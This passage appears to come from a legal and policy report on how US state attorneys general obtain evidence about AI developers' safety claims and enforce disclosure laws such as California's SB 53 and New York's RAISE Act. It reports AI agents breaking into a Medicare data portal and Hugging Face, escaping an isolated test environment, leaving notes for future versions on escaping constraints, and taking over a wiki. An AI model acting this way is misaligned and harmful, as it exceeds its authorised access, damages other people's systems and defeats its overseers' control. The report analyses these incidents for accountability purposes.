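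Notification laws can't do much about breaches that companies successfully hide. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that US companies disclosed with attacks that outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month when a hidden attack came out, against 0.7% for a disclosed one. The paper concluded that companies tend to withhold the more serious attacks. Some of the larger fall could be a reaction to the cover-up itself, so the prices may overstate how much worse the hidden attacks were. Either way, companies that expected to keep an attack secret had a financial reason to try.

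A legal duty to report breaches doesn't guarantee prompt reporting. Australia has had a national data breach notification law since 2018. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports an official audit's finding that Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's Medicare health insurance system, reported 117 of 165 breaches to the privacy regulator 50 days or more after learning of them.

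The studies by Romanosky and by Bisogni measure the effect of having a law but don't isolate the effect of enforcing it, so we can't tell from them whether the Uber settlement led other companies to disclose sooner. Identity theft is also a poor guide to AI incidents. When an AI agent breaks into a computer, the most urgent reason to tell the owner is that someone else could still exploit the same weakness.

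### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website where Services Australia publishes Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of government emails and messages. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had been assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get private data from another government body, then made the Medicare website's server carry out its instructions and obtained both public and non-public data.

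| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff read the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw |
| By 24 September | The government announces the breach |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |

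News reports often give the delay as 84 days, counting from 18 June, the US date of the agent's break-in, but that figure combines two periods. For up to 54 days, OpenAI apparently had the evidence in its records but had not recognised it. The company found the incident while reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs after its agents' intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face in July. It then knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it told the agency. It may have known for longer, because the security team had written the incident down by 12 August but could have discovered it earlier.

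OpenAI eventually made contact through a public inbox for cybersecurity tips, which staff checked once a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and that Marles said Altman did not mention the breach. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the government a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. GM's staff had also delayed while they worked out how to present their problem. OpenAI's delay was much shorter and nobody is known to have been hurt, but because it too wanted a complete account first, a government server stayed exposed for another month.

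OpenAI has not defended the delay. Its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for both the intrusion and the company's response. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company then conceded it had botched the handling of the incident when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October.

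On this evidence, OpenAI seems not to have known about the breach during the first period and to have been slow to disclose it during the second. The public facts don't support calling this concealment, because OpenAI reported the breach voluntarily, before any journalist or the government had discovered it. Services Australia's record is worse in one respect, because it took longer than 29 days to report most of its breaches to the privacy regulator.

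Whether OpenAI minimised the breach is less clear. In its email, OpenAI called the problem a "security vulnerability", but it also admitted that the agent had read internal files and created a test file on the server. It said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information or credentials, such as passwords and login keys. A later iTnews headline, *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal*, contradicts that. If the headline is right, OpenAI may have made an honest mistake in September, as Blackbaud may have done in July 2020. The important question would then be how quickly OpenAI corrected it after learning the truth.

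A US attorney general would have struggled to find a duty to disclose if the same thing had happened to a state's own health statistics website. State breach laws would probably not apply unless the agent had taken personal information. A duty based on exclusive knowledge would also be doubtful, because the agency was not OpenAI's customer in the relevant sense and ordinary ChatGPT users could not use the internal agent. The remaining basis for a case would be OpenAI's earlier statements. If the company had told the public during those 29 days that it knew of no other intrusions, that statement would have been false because it left out Medicare.

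The first period, before the developer discovers the incident, could also matter. If a developer says it monitors its agents but needs a retrospective review to find out that one broke into a government server, an AG has good reason to question the monitoring claim. The AG wouldn't have to prove that the developer concealed anything. If legal risk began only when a developer discovered an incident, the developer would be safer leaving its old logs unread.

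OpenAI's handling of another incident came closer to concealment. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that a swarm of the company's agents took over a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the takeover for weeks. Their knowledge would help an AG prove that OpenAI knew about the incident while it stayed silent, but the AG would still have to show that the company had a duty to disclose it.

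## California and New York laws on frontier AI disclosure

Under consumer law, an attorney general can act on a hidden incident only if it made one of the developer's statements misleading or the developer had some other duty to disclose it. California and New York have passed laws that create such duties for developers of the most powerful AI models. The largest developers have to publish a frontier AI framework, avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk, and report certain incidents to the state by a deadline. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

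### Who California's SB 53 covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first law of its kind in the country and less strict than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a group of experts. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the group cited tobacco companies' concealment of the link between smoking and cancer to argue that AI developers should disclose what they know about their models' risks.

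The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, counting any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

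| Duty or penalty under SB 53 | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Basic facts only | Basic facts and risk assessments |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid misleading statements about following its framework | No | Yes |
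| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty for a violation | None in SB 53 | Up to $1 million |

Most of these duties concern catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

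- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Many of the safety claims that attorneys general have challenged do not involve risks on this scale. If a developer exaggerates how well its chatbot protects teenagers from self-harm, or how rarely it makes mistakes in medical notes, the state still has to rely on consumer law.

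### Frameworks as binding promises

A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, what protections it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a significant change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the reasons for the change.

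SB 53 does not set a minimum standard for these policies. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the state cannot verify whether companies keep their commitments. It also points out that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use. However, a company that promised in its framework to reduce such risks would have to keep that promise, which could lead companies to promise less.

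Even so, the duty to comply makes an attorney general's job much easier. If a framework says the developer will pause when a model crosses a certain threshold, a deception case over that promise would depend largely on what the company intended and whether it was addressing customers. Under SB 53, the attorney general has to prove only that the model crossed the threshold and the developer did not pause, even if no customer read the framework.

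Developers must also publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can remove details to protect trade secrets or security, but they generally must explain what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

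The public learns less about models that a developer uses only internally. Large developers send summaries of the risks from these models to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but the summaries are confidential.

### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 bans "materially false or misleading" claims by any frontier developer about the catastrophic risks its models pose or how it manages them. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither ban covers a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

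That exception covers only statements that are both made in good faith and reasonable. If an executive says the company tested whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, and honestly believes it but never asked the team responsible, the statement is in good faith but probably not reasonable. A careless company could therefore still violate SB 53. The exception does make SB 53 somewhat more lenient than the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which has no general exception for honest mistakes.

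In other respects the ban is broader than consumer law. It also covers statements that are neither advertising nor aimed at customers, so a developer could violate it in a research paper or in testimony to lawmakers. The Legislature did not define "materially", but its stated purpose was to give "the government and the public" accurate information. An AG could argue that a false statement was material because it would have mattered to officials deciding how to respond to a risk, even if it would not have affected anyone's choice of chatbot.

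The claim "All internal tests are monitored" could fall under the ban if the monitoring is part of how the developer manages catastrophic risk. "Safety is core to our mission" would probably be too vague to be covered, as it is under consumer law.

### Which incidents developers must report

There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy.)
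- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only the last of these can happen without anyone being harmed. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

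Both states' deadlines run from when the developer discovers an incident, so they don't begin if the developer misses the incident because it doesn't read its logs. OpenAI took weeks to recognise its agent's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal, and those weeks would not have counted. It then waited at least 29 days, nearly twice California's limit. However, a similar intrusion in California would probably not have been reportable, because this one injured nobody and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI.

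Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, though the state can share them with lawmakers, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. A developer could therefore report a serious incident on time and never tell its customers.

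A confidential report still limits what the developer can say in public. If the developer tells the state that a model deceived its monitors, then publishes a system card denying that this has ever happened, it violates the ban on misleading statements. The report would be strong evidence that the developer knew the denial was false.

### Stolen weights that have injured nobody

Suppose hackers steal the weights of a model that its developer believes could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer finds out the next day, and nobody has yet used the stolen copy to hurt anyone.

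SB 53 does not require the developer to report the theft, because it has not caused death or injury, no catastrophic risk has materialised, and the model did not deceive anyone. The 24-hour rule on imminent danger does not cover the theft either, because it applies only to an event that already qualifies as a critical safety incident. If the thieves injure someone a year later, the developer must report the theft once it discovers the connection, but by then the state has lost its best chance to prevent the injury.

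State breach-notification laws would probably not cover the theft of a model's weights, which are not personal information in the usual sense, so the attorney general would have to look at what the developer had said. The developer's framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights. The attorney general could investigate whether the company had followed those practices, although weights can be stolen even when security is good. If the company also promised in its framework to report any theft, failing to report one would be a violation. And if the company said after the theft that its most dangerous models were secure, the attorney general would have a good case under the ban on misleading statements.

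This gap is hard to justify because reporting the theft of a dangerous model's weights is most useful before anyone has been hurt. An early version of the bill would have covered such thefts.

### What the Legislature weakened

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection examined SB 53 in July 2025 and again in September, after the bill's sponsors had narrowed it to address opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The July version, with the changes the committee proposed that month, differed from the final law in several ways.

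| Subject | July 2025 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only after death or injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable after death, injury or property damage | Reportable only after death or injury |
| Model reaches a dangerous capability for the first time | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
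| Risk assessments of internal models | Published | Confidential summaries |
| Revenue of a large developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Highest possible penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The sponsors also added the exception for reasonable good-faith statements and removed the attorney general's power to update which companies the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes every year, and the Legislature will decide whether to adopt them.

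The July version reserved its $10 million maximum penalty for a company that knowingly broke the law in a way that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, and had done so before. A first violation of that kind carried up to $1 million. The maximum was $100,000 for a knowing violation that created no such risk and $10,000 for an unknowing one. The final law therefore lowers the maximum for repeat violations of the most serious kind, but raises it tenfold for a developer that knowingly lies about a test without endangering anyone.

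The final version of California's SB 53 passed the Assembly 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Anthropic supported the bill and OpenAI opposed it. OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law in August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

### How the penalty works

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. It applies when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Some summaries misstate the maximum. The United States Studies Centre, for example, gives $10 million for repeated violations, which is not in the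 final law.

The clause does not define a violation. If a developer releases a model without three tests that its framework requires, the AG could count one release or three missing tests. In the pelvic mesh case, the courts let California count each leaflet and website visit, but the maximum penalty was $2,500 per violation of each law. A judge might be much more reluctant to count every visit to a misleading system card if each could carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

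The AG may also be able to sue over a breach of SB 53 under the UCL's ban on "unlawful" practices. Such a suit could lead to an injunction, which SB 53's penalty clause does not mention, and could reach smaller frontier developers, which that clause does not cover. SB 53 expressly preserves remedies under existing law, which favours the AG. A smaller developer would reply that the Legislature deliberately left it out of the penalty clause. UCL penalties are at most $2,500 per violation, so the state would need 400 violations to match a single maximum penalty of $1 million under SB 53. It could reach that number quickly by counting each website visit as a violation.

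### The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. Within days, the Midas Project, a campaign group, accused the company of breaking SB 53.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the high-risk threshold and that OpenAI appeared to have released it without the safeguards.

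OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It argued that the framework requires the extra safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work independently for long periods. It accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model.

Under SB 53, the attorney general could claim that OpenAI falsely said it was following its framework, or that it failed to follow the framework. The exception for reasonable good-faith statements might protect OpenAI from the first claim, but it does not apply to the second. If the Midas Project's reading is correct and the safeguards were missing, OpenAI broke the law even if it honestly misunderstood its own policy, though a court could treat an honest mistake as less severe when setting the penalty.

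It is unclear which reading is correct. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the company that drafted it, and the AG could ask for the same here. OpenAI could reply that the state should not penalise a company for breaking a rule whose meaning was uncertain. SB 53 does not settle this. The AG could also argue that the clarification changed the framework, in which case OpenAI had 30 days to publish the modified version and explain the change.

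Even on OpenAI's reading, the AG would want to know how the company measured autonomy. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) states that the model can take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". That is a good reason to ask for the test results, though it doesn't prove the model had the kind of autonomy the framework describes, since a person may be supervising those tasks.

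The allegation was serious enough to investigate. OpenAI's admission that the wording was ambiguous makes the Midas Project's reading harder to dismiss, but it also makes it harder to show that OpenAI knowingly ignored a clear rule. The July version of SB 53 would have handled such ambiguity better, because it required developers to describe their policies "in specific detail" and would eventually have required auditors to report any passage too unclear for them to judge compliance. The final law has neither requirement, so a vague framework is safer for a developer than a precise one.

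In September 2026 the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This allegation could be easier to test, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document. The AG would still have to show that the promise was part of OpenAI's framework, or that SB 53 itself required publication.

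California's attorney general had not publicly announced an enforcement action over either allegation by early December 2026.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Legislature then replaced most of the text with rules closer to California's, and Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

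New York's RAISE Act uses the same computing threshold as SB 53 and covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the final version also adopts California's $500 million revenue test for large developers. It also cuts the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they were: a first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million, and a later one up to $3 million. The maximum for later violations is still three times the maximum under SB 53.

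New York also gives developers much less time than California to report an incident, 72 hours rather than 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* says the 72 hours start when the developer identifies a qualifying incident. A company that is still deciding whether an event qualifies could argue that the 72 hours have not started. An AG would then want to know when the company's staff first had enough information to decide.

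Reports go to New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. A new office there will supervise large developers and can write detailed rules. California's law lets agencies make rules only on narrow points, such as accepting federal reporting standards in place of the state's own. Before developing or running a frontier model in New York, a large developer must give the office information about its ownership and contacts and pay a share of the office's costs. PolicyRisk reports that the office can fine companies $1,000 a day if this information is missing or false.

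The office handles those fines, while New York's attorney general can sue large developers that fail to report as required or make false statements. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act. Splitting enforcement between the office and the attorney general could help the attorney general, because the office's staff will deal with developers regularly and may notice problems sooner than a consumer-protection lawyer would. It could also slow enforcement if each waits for the other to act.

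The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the states with laws on frontier developers' transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Attorneys general in other states have to rely mainly on consumer law, but they can read the frameworks that developers publish to comply with California's law. If a framework contains a false statement, an attorney general in Texas or Florida can quote it in a deception case.

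New York's attorney general could not seek penalties under the RAISE Act in 2026 because the law was not yet in force. As of early December 2026, no public reports described California's attorney general seeking a penalty under SB 53. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reported in September that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face, and that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, thought its narrower scope had been a mistake.

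## How attorneys general obtain evidence from AI developers

Outsiders rarely see the test results, logs and internal messages that would show whether an AI developer's safety claims are true. An attorney general can demand these records before filing a lawsuit. Attorneys general can also learn about them from employees or, in OpenAI's case, through an agreement the company made in 2025. Several states sent OpenAI subpoenas in 2026.

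### What a subpoena can demand

An investigative subpoena, which many states call a civil investigative demand, orders a company to hand over documents, answer questions or testify. An AG doesn't need proof of a violation to issue one, since the purpose is to look for proof. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a case about the FTC, the US Supreme Court said an agency may investigate on suspicion alone, or to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law. The agency must have authority over the subject, and its demand must be reasonably specific and relevant. State courts generally apply similar tests, though some statutes also require the AG to have reason to believe there was a violation.

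Attorneys general often issue subpoenas after complaints or news reports, but they can also do so when a company's public statements conflict. New Jersey investigated First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a chain of anti-abortion pregnancy centres, partly because it seemed to describe itself differently to donors and clients, according to Oyez, a website about the US Supreme Court. An attorney general could similarly compare an AI developer's page for parents with its system card.

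Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI followed the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), dated 20 August, relies on the state's consumer-protection statute and makes 16 requests. It orders OpenAI to

- identify everyone involved in the intrusion or the tests that led to it;
- hand over all material about how it discovered the intrusion;
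- describe the safety measures it used during those tests;
- produce documents about any other unauthorised intrusion by its models;
- name every employee, officer or agent who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model test.

OpenAI had 25 days to respond and had to list any relevant documents that no longer existed, saying who had destroyed them and why. The person who compiled the response had to swear that the search was complete and that nobody had concealed or altered anything. Alabama also asked for the dates and times when each file was created, changed and last opened, which could help establish when OpenAI's staff learned of the intrusion.

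None of Alabama's 16 requests directly covers OpenAI's advertising or its earlier public claims about safety, which is surprising in a consumer-protection investigation. Alabama can find the published claims itself, but to show that OpenAI knew a claim was false, it would also want drafts of the claim and any comments from safety staff. The request for material about safety policies might include some of these.

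The request for the names of employees who raised concerns is the most contentious. It has no date limit, as The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out. These employees could be valuable witnesses, and their warnings could show what the company knew. But the request requires OpenAI to list its internal critics, which may make staff less willing to put concerns in writing. Alabama could have asked for the complaints with codes in place of names, then requested the names of the people it wanted to interview.

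### Challenging a subpoena, and the First Choice ruling

Companies that receive a subpoena usually start by negotiating for fewer documents or more time. If that fails, they can ask a state court to cancel or narrow the subpoena because it is irrelevant, too burdensome or outside the AG's authority. Many state subpoenas are "non-self-executing", meaning that a court can punish a company for refusing only if the AG first obtains a court order to comply and the company disobeys it.

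Until 2026 it was unclear whether the target of such a subpoena could challenge it in federal court before a state court had ordered the target to comply. In 2023 New Jersey subpoenaed First Choice for, among other things, evidence for its medical claims and information about its donors. First Choice argued in federal court that the demand for donor information violated its First Amendment right of association, but the lower courts held that the challenge was premature.

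On 29 April 2026 the US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) explains that the subpoena had already injured First Choice, so it could sue. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that demands for private donor information discourage people from associating with a group even if only officials will see their names. Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026) notes that the opinion compared the case to Alabama's demands for information from the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, in the 1950s. The Court found an injury even though the subpoena was non-self-executing and the AG later promised not to publish the information.

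In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back to the appeals court without deciding whether the subpoena was valid. Barnes & Thornburg's *Supreme Court Paves the Way for State Investigatory Subpoena Challenges* adds that companies still need facts showing that a subpoena causes concrete harm or is too broad.

King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) calls the ruling a "potentially powerful tool" for recipients of demands for information, especially when a demand burdens speech or association. The ruling probably won't help an AI developer much if the attorney general wants test results and incident logs, because these don't reveal who supports a cause. OpenAI would have a better argument against Alabama's request for the names of staff who raised concerns, though the comparison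 with donors is still imperfect, because employees who criticise a company's safety tests may have more to fear from the company than from the state.

Some of the states now investigating AI companies wanted this outcome. Florida's Attorney General supported First Choice against New Jersey in the *Brief of Florida, 18 Other States, and the Arizona Legislature* (2025), and Florida's own investigators may now face similar federal challenges.

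### The multistate investigation of OpenAI

A group of state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June 2026. New York's attorney general sent the subpoena, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*, citing the New York Times, lists New York and Colorado among the lead states.

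The subpoena covered much more than chatbot safety. Goddard (2026), in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's list of subjects:

- advertising, and how OpenAI keeps users engaged;
- consumer and health data;
- activities related to minors and older people;
- deep learning models, and "model sycophancy";
- company policies.

Records about engagement and sycophancy could together show whether OpenAI's staff knew that a flattering version of ChatGPT kept people using it for longer. That knowledge could help explain why the company released that version, and an AG could compare the records with what the company told the public about the sycophancy.

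It is unclear how many states joined the OpenAI investigation. Bernama's *OpenAI Being Investigated By Coalition Of 42 US State Attorneys General* (2026) attributes the number in its headline to the Wall Street Journal. The Associated Press reported only "several states". Condon (2026), in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, says the AP asked a dozen AGs for details the next day and had received no answers. No official statement has confirmed the number 42. It may be correct, but 42 AGs also signed the December 2025 letter to AI companies, and signing that letter does not mean they joined the investigation.

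OpenAI confirmed the investigation and said it intended to "engage constructively". It also pointed to its age-prediction system, its tools for parents and its ban on advertising aimed at children. Its statements about these measures are also safety claims, and the attorneys general can use the subpoena to check whether the measures work as described.

The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* explains that in a typical multistate investigation, one AG coordinates the work and serves a single subpoena, and the states share what they learn. This helps small offices that could not review millions of documents alone, and spares the company from answering the same questions dozens of times. It can also be slow, because the states have to agree on what to do with the evidence. Each state can still act separately. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the multistate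 subpoena arrived, and Alabama sent its own subpoena ten weeks after the multistate one.

### The 15-state letter about Hugging Face

On 3 August 2026, 15 AGs led by Brenna Bird of Iowa wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the Hugging Face intrusion. According to their letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026), OpenAI had tested an agent's hacking ability without its usual safeguards, and the agent escaped from an environment that should have been isolated. The AGs alleged that OpenAI realised its own agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

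Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* identifies the signatories as Republicans. The attorneys general of New York and Colorado are Democrats, so OpenAI was under pressure from both parties. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* lists Alaska among the signatories, but Arkansas's attorney general signed the letter instead.

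The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material, including records of earlier intrusions, internal investigations, safety policies for tests, and complaints about safeguards. They warned that failing to do so could lead to sanctions for spoliation, the destruction or loss of evidence. A company generally has to keep relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. After this letter, OpenAI would have difficulty claiming that it didn't expect one, so it would need to suspend any automatic deletion of relevant logs.

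The request also covered "all materials" about the unreleased model involved. If these include the model's weights, OpenAI might have to keep a copy of a model it would otherwise delete as too dangerous. An AG's expert might need the copy to repeat the test, but a stolen copy could cause far more harm than a stolen email. The company and the AGs would do better to agree on secure storage than to let a court decide later what "materials" means.

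The AGs also demanded that OpenAI protect staff who lawfully reported wrongdoing, and that it stop all internal tests that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking until it could run the tests safely. The letter did not have the force of a court order. If OpenAI refused to stop, an AG would have to persuade a judge that the tests broke the law or threatened serious harm.

Stopping the tests would prevent another escape during testing, but OpenAI would then know less about what its models could do before it released them. It would be better to stop only the tests that lack proper isolation and live monitoring. The letter allows this, because the AGs would let testing resume once OpenAI showed that it could control the tests.

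Most of the letter's facts came from news reports, a Hugging Face report and OpenAI's own account. One allegation came from a Reuters story, which said an agent had left notes for future versions on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. The AGs asked OpenAI to preserve any such notes, and 17 days later Alabama demanded them by subpoena in almost the same words. Press reports based on unnamed sources may be too weak to prove a case, but an AG can use them to decide exactly what to ask for. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California opened its own investigation in September and then served a subpoena.

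### OpenAI's restructuring agreements

California and Delaware have another source of information about OpenAI because a nonprofit controls it. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Under Delaware law, the AG represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". California's AG supervises charitable assets held in that state. In 2024, OpenAI planned to free its business from the nonprofit's control, but after both AGs intervened, it instead proposed a for-profit company that the nonprofit would still control.

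The two AGs agreed not to object in October 2025. According to the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI made several commitments about safety:

- Directors of the for-profit company must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
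- The committee's chair does not sit on the for-profit's board but can attend its meetings and receives its information about safety.
- OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others".

The last of these is so vague that OpenAI could satisfy it with almost any safety feature. The committee's power to halt a release is much more specific, but OpenAI did not promise that the committee would ever use it.

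California also gained continuing access to the company. Senior members of the for-profit must be available to meet the AG's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. OpenAI must provide "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission" and advance notice of any material change to the safety committee's authority. It must give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to changes such as a new owner or a different mission for the for-profit. The AG can hire experts to review those transactions at the nonprofit's expense. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar safety commitments, as well as advance notice to Delaware of significant governance changes.

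| | Consumer-protection subpoena | California's agreement with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Law on deceptive and unfair practices | Law on charities |
| Companies covered | Any business subject to the state's law | OpenAI only |
| When the AG can use it | During an investigation | Continuously, without suspecting a violation |
| Information available | Documents and answers the AG specifies | Regular meetings, general information and notice of certain changes |
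| If the company refuses | AG asks a court to enforce the subpoena | AG can take the dispute to court in San Francisco |

The agreement doesn't expressly require OpenAI to report safety incidents. California could argue that "timely information about its operations" includes an agent breaking into another company, but OpenAI could say the phrase covers only general progress. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that critics thought the deal was "full of holes", and the lack of a clear duty to report incidents is a serious one. Requiring OpenAI to notify the AG of any loss-of-control incident would have been more useful than adding another meeting.

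The agreement does not prevent California from suing OpenAI under consumer law. The attorney general reserved all rights and agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had left out no facts material to the review. If OpenAI had concealed a serious safety problem during that review, California could argue that the state was no longer bound by the agreement.

### What employees can tell the attorney general

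A subpoena works best when the AG knows what to ask for, and an employee can supply that knowledge. SB 53 added protections for staff at frontier developers, set out in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025). They mainly cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can go to the AG if they have reasonable cause to believe there is a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

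California's older whistleblower law also protects other employees, but only if they report a suspected violation of the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains how the two laws interact.

| Person reporting to the AG | Suspected violation of law | Catastrophic danger with no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Employee responsible for critical safety risks | Protected | Protected |
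| Other employee | Protected | Not protected by these laws |
| Contractor or outside evaluator | Generally not protected | Generally not protected |

The older law matters a lot for deception cases because misleading the public is itself illegal. A marketing employee who reasonably believes the company is lying to parents about ChatGPT's controls can report it to the AG, even though the lie has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The exclusion of contractors is a bigger gap, since developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. A long-term contractor might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but few would want to rely on that before reporting their client.

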